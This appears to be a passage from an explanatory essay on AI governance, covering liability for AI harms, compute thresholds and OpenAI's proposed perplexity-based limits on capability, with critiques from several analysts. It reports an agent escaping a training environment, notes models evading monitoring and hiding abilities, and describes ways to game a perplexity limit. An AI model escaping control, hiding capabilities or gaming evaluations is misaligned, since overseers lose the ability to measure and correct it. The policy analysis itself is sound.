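Liability requires a company to compensate the people it harms. Regulators don't have to predict the harm, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to look for dangers that it understands better than any outsider. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over its painkiller Vioxx.

Victims still have to prove the cause. In the placebo trial, Vioxx raised the rate of clots and related problems to 1.92 times the normal rate. If the same held for everyone who took the drug, it would have caused about 48 percent of the cases among them:

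share caused by the drug = (1.92 − 1) ÷ 1.92 ≈ 0.48

American civil courts generally ask whether the product more likely than not caused the injury, a probability above 50 percent. On this evidence alone, every patient would narrowly lose, even though the drug had harmed almost half of them. Lawyers can present other evidence about a particular patient, but someone who became depressed while using a chatbot would have the same difficulty proving the cause.

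Liability also leaves some unforeseen harms uncovered. In negligence cases, courts ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger. European product-liability law doesn't require negligence, but it generally exempts a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The makers of CFCs might well have used that defence before 1974.

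Very large harms weaken the deterrent, because no company can pay more than it has. If p is the probability of a disaster, H the harm it would do and W everything the company could pay, then:

expected cost to the company = p × (the smaller of H and W)

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so one worth $100 billion that risks a $1 trillion disaster bears a tenth of the expected cost. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

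In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this. When an AI system does a harm that its developer can pay for, and the harm could easily have become an uninsurable disaster, the court would add extra damages for the disaster that didn't happen. Suppose the system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 trillion disaster, an average loss of $1 billion a year. If a related near miss reaches court once every five years, then:

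extra damages = $1 billion a year × 5 years = $5 billion

The company would face the full expected cost while it could still pay. But the court would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. If its expert put the chance at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the damages would fall from $5 billion to $5 million. American courts would also have trouble awarding such large damages, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. Some disasters might happen without any near miss reaching court first.

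Lawmakers have been cautious about going this far. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators traded away liability provisions from SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Heavy liability can drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping-cough vaccine led most of its American manufacturers to stop making it, and Congress set up a compensation fund in 1986 to keep vaccines available.

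The most serious objection is that no court can remedy a catastrophe. Money can make up for lost income or a damaged building, but it cannot bring back the dead, and a large enough disaster would leave no working court to award it.

### Stopping before the first disaster

Staged release, incident reporting and liability all improve with experience. Merck could withdraw Vioxx, and Congress could change the law before the next dangerous drug. Learning this way requires people to survive the first case and still be able to act on it. If an AI system escaped human control permanently, or someone used a published model to start a deadly pandemic, it would be too late to apply the lesson or reverse the harm. The possibility of such a disaster is the best reason to set some limits before anything goes wrong, even if nobody can say how likely it is.

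Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, warned that humanity might irreversibly cross a threshold by creating superhuman general-purpose AI. He proposed hard limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train and run AI models. Such a limit doesn't require a list of harms, but it depends on danger rising with computing power.

Computing power has become a less reliable measure since then. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 applies to models above that threshold, so some of the most capable models may fall outside its incident rules.

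In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier.

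Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of writing. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word (or fragment of a word) that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid developers from building models with a perplexity below a certain value.

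Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but identified three drawbacks. One is that the measure takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, as 凤凰网科技 reports it, makes the point well:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
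|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, though their capability differed by 22 points.

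Kaplan also objects to how companies might respond to a limit. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, but outside analysts have raised similar problems.

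Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of cheating. A very capable model could give every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text would then be infinite, so it would pass any limit. Somebody would notice this trick, but subtler ones might work. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them up, so that progress could speed up suddenly once the limit loosened or a company broke it. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay would give more time and companies could improve a flawed standard later.

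A limit on perplexity might delay progress only modestly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models with published weights that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their capabilities improved about 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for them, and companies facing a limit would probably work harder on everything it didn't cover.

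A limit that works also delays benefits. Altman and Brockman point to scientific discovery, new treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building more capable AI. Limits can also set companies back. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

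A government could weigh these costs without a firm estimate of the danger by working out how much safety the delay would have to buy. Suppose a one-year pause would forgo $500 billion of benefits, and the disaster would cost $100 trillion. Then:

reduction in risk needed = $500 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.5 percentage points

The pause would be worthwhile only if it lowered the total chance of disaster by more than that. People would have to use the year to make AI safer, because merely postponing the disaster would not be enough. Experts would still disagree about whether people could do this, but the question would be definite. Putting a price on human extinction is much harder, and many people would reject the attempt.

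Altman and Brockman's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to adjudicate, with technical auditors who read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities a company has hidden. Those auditors would need extensive access, but they would at least know what they were looking for.
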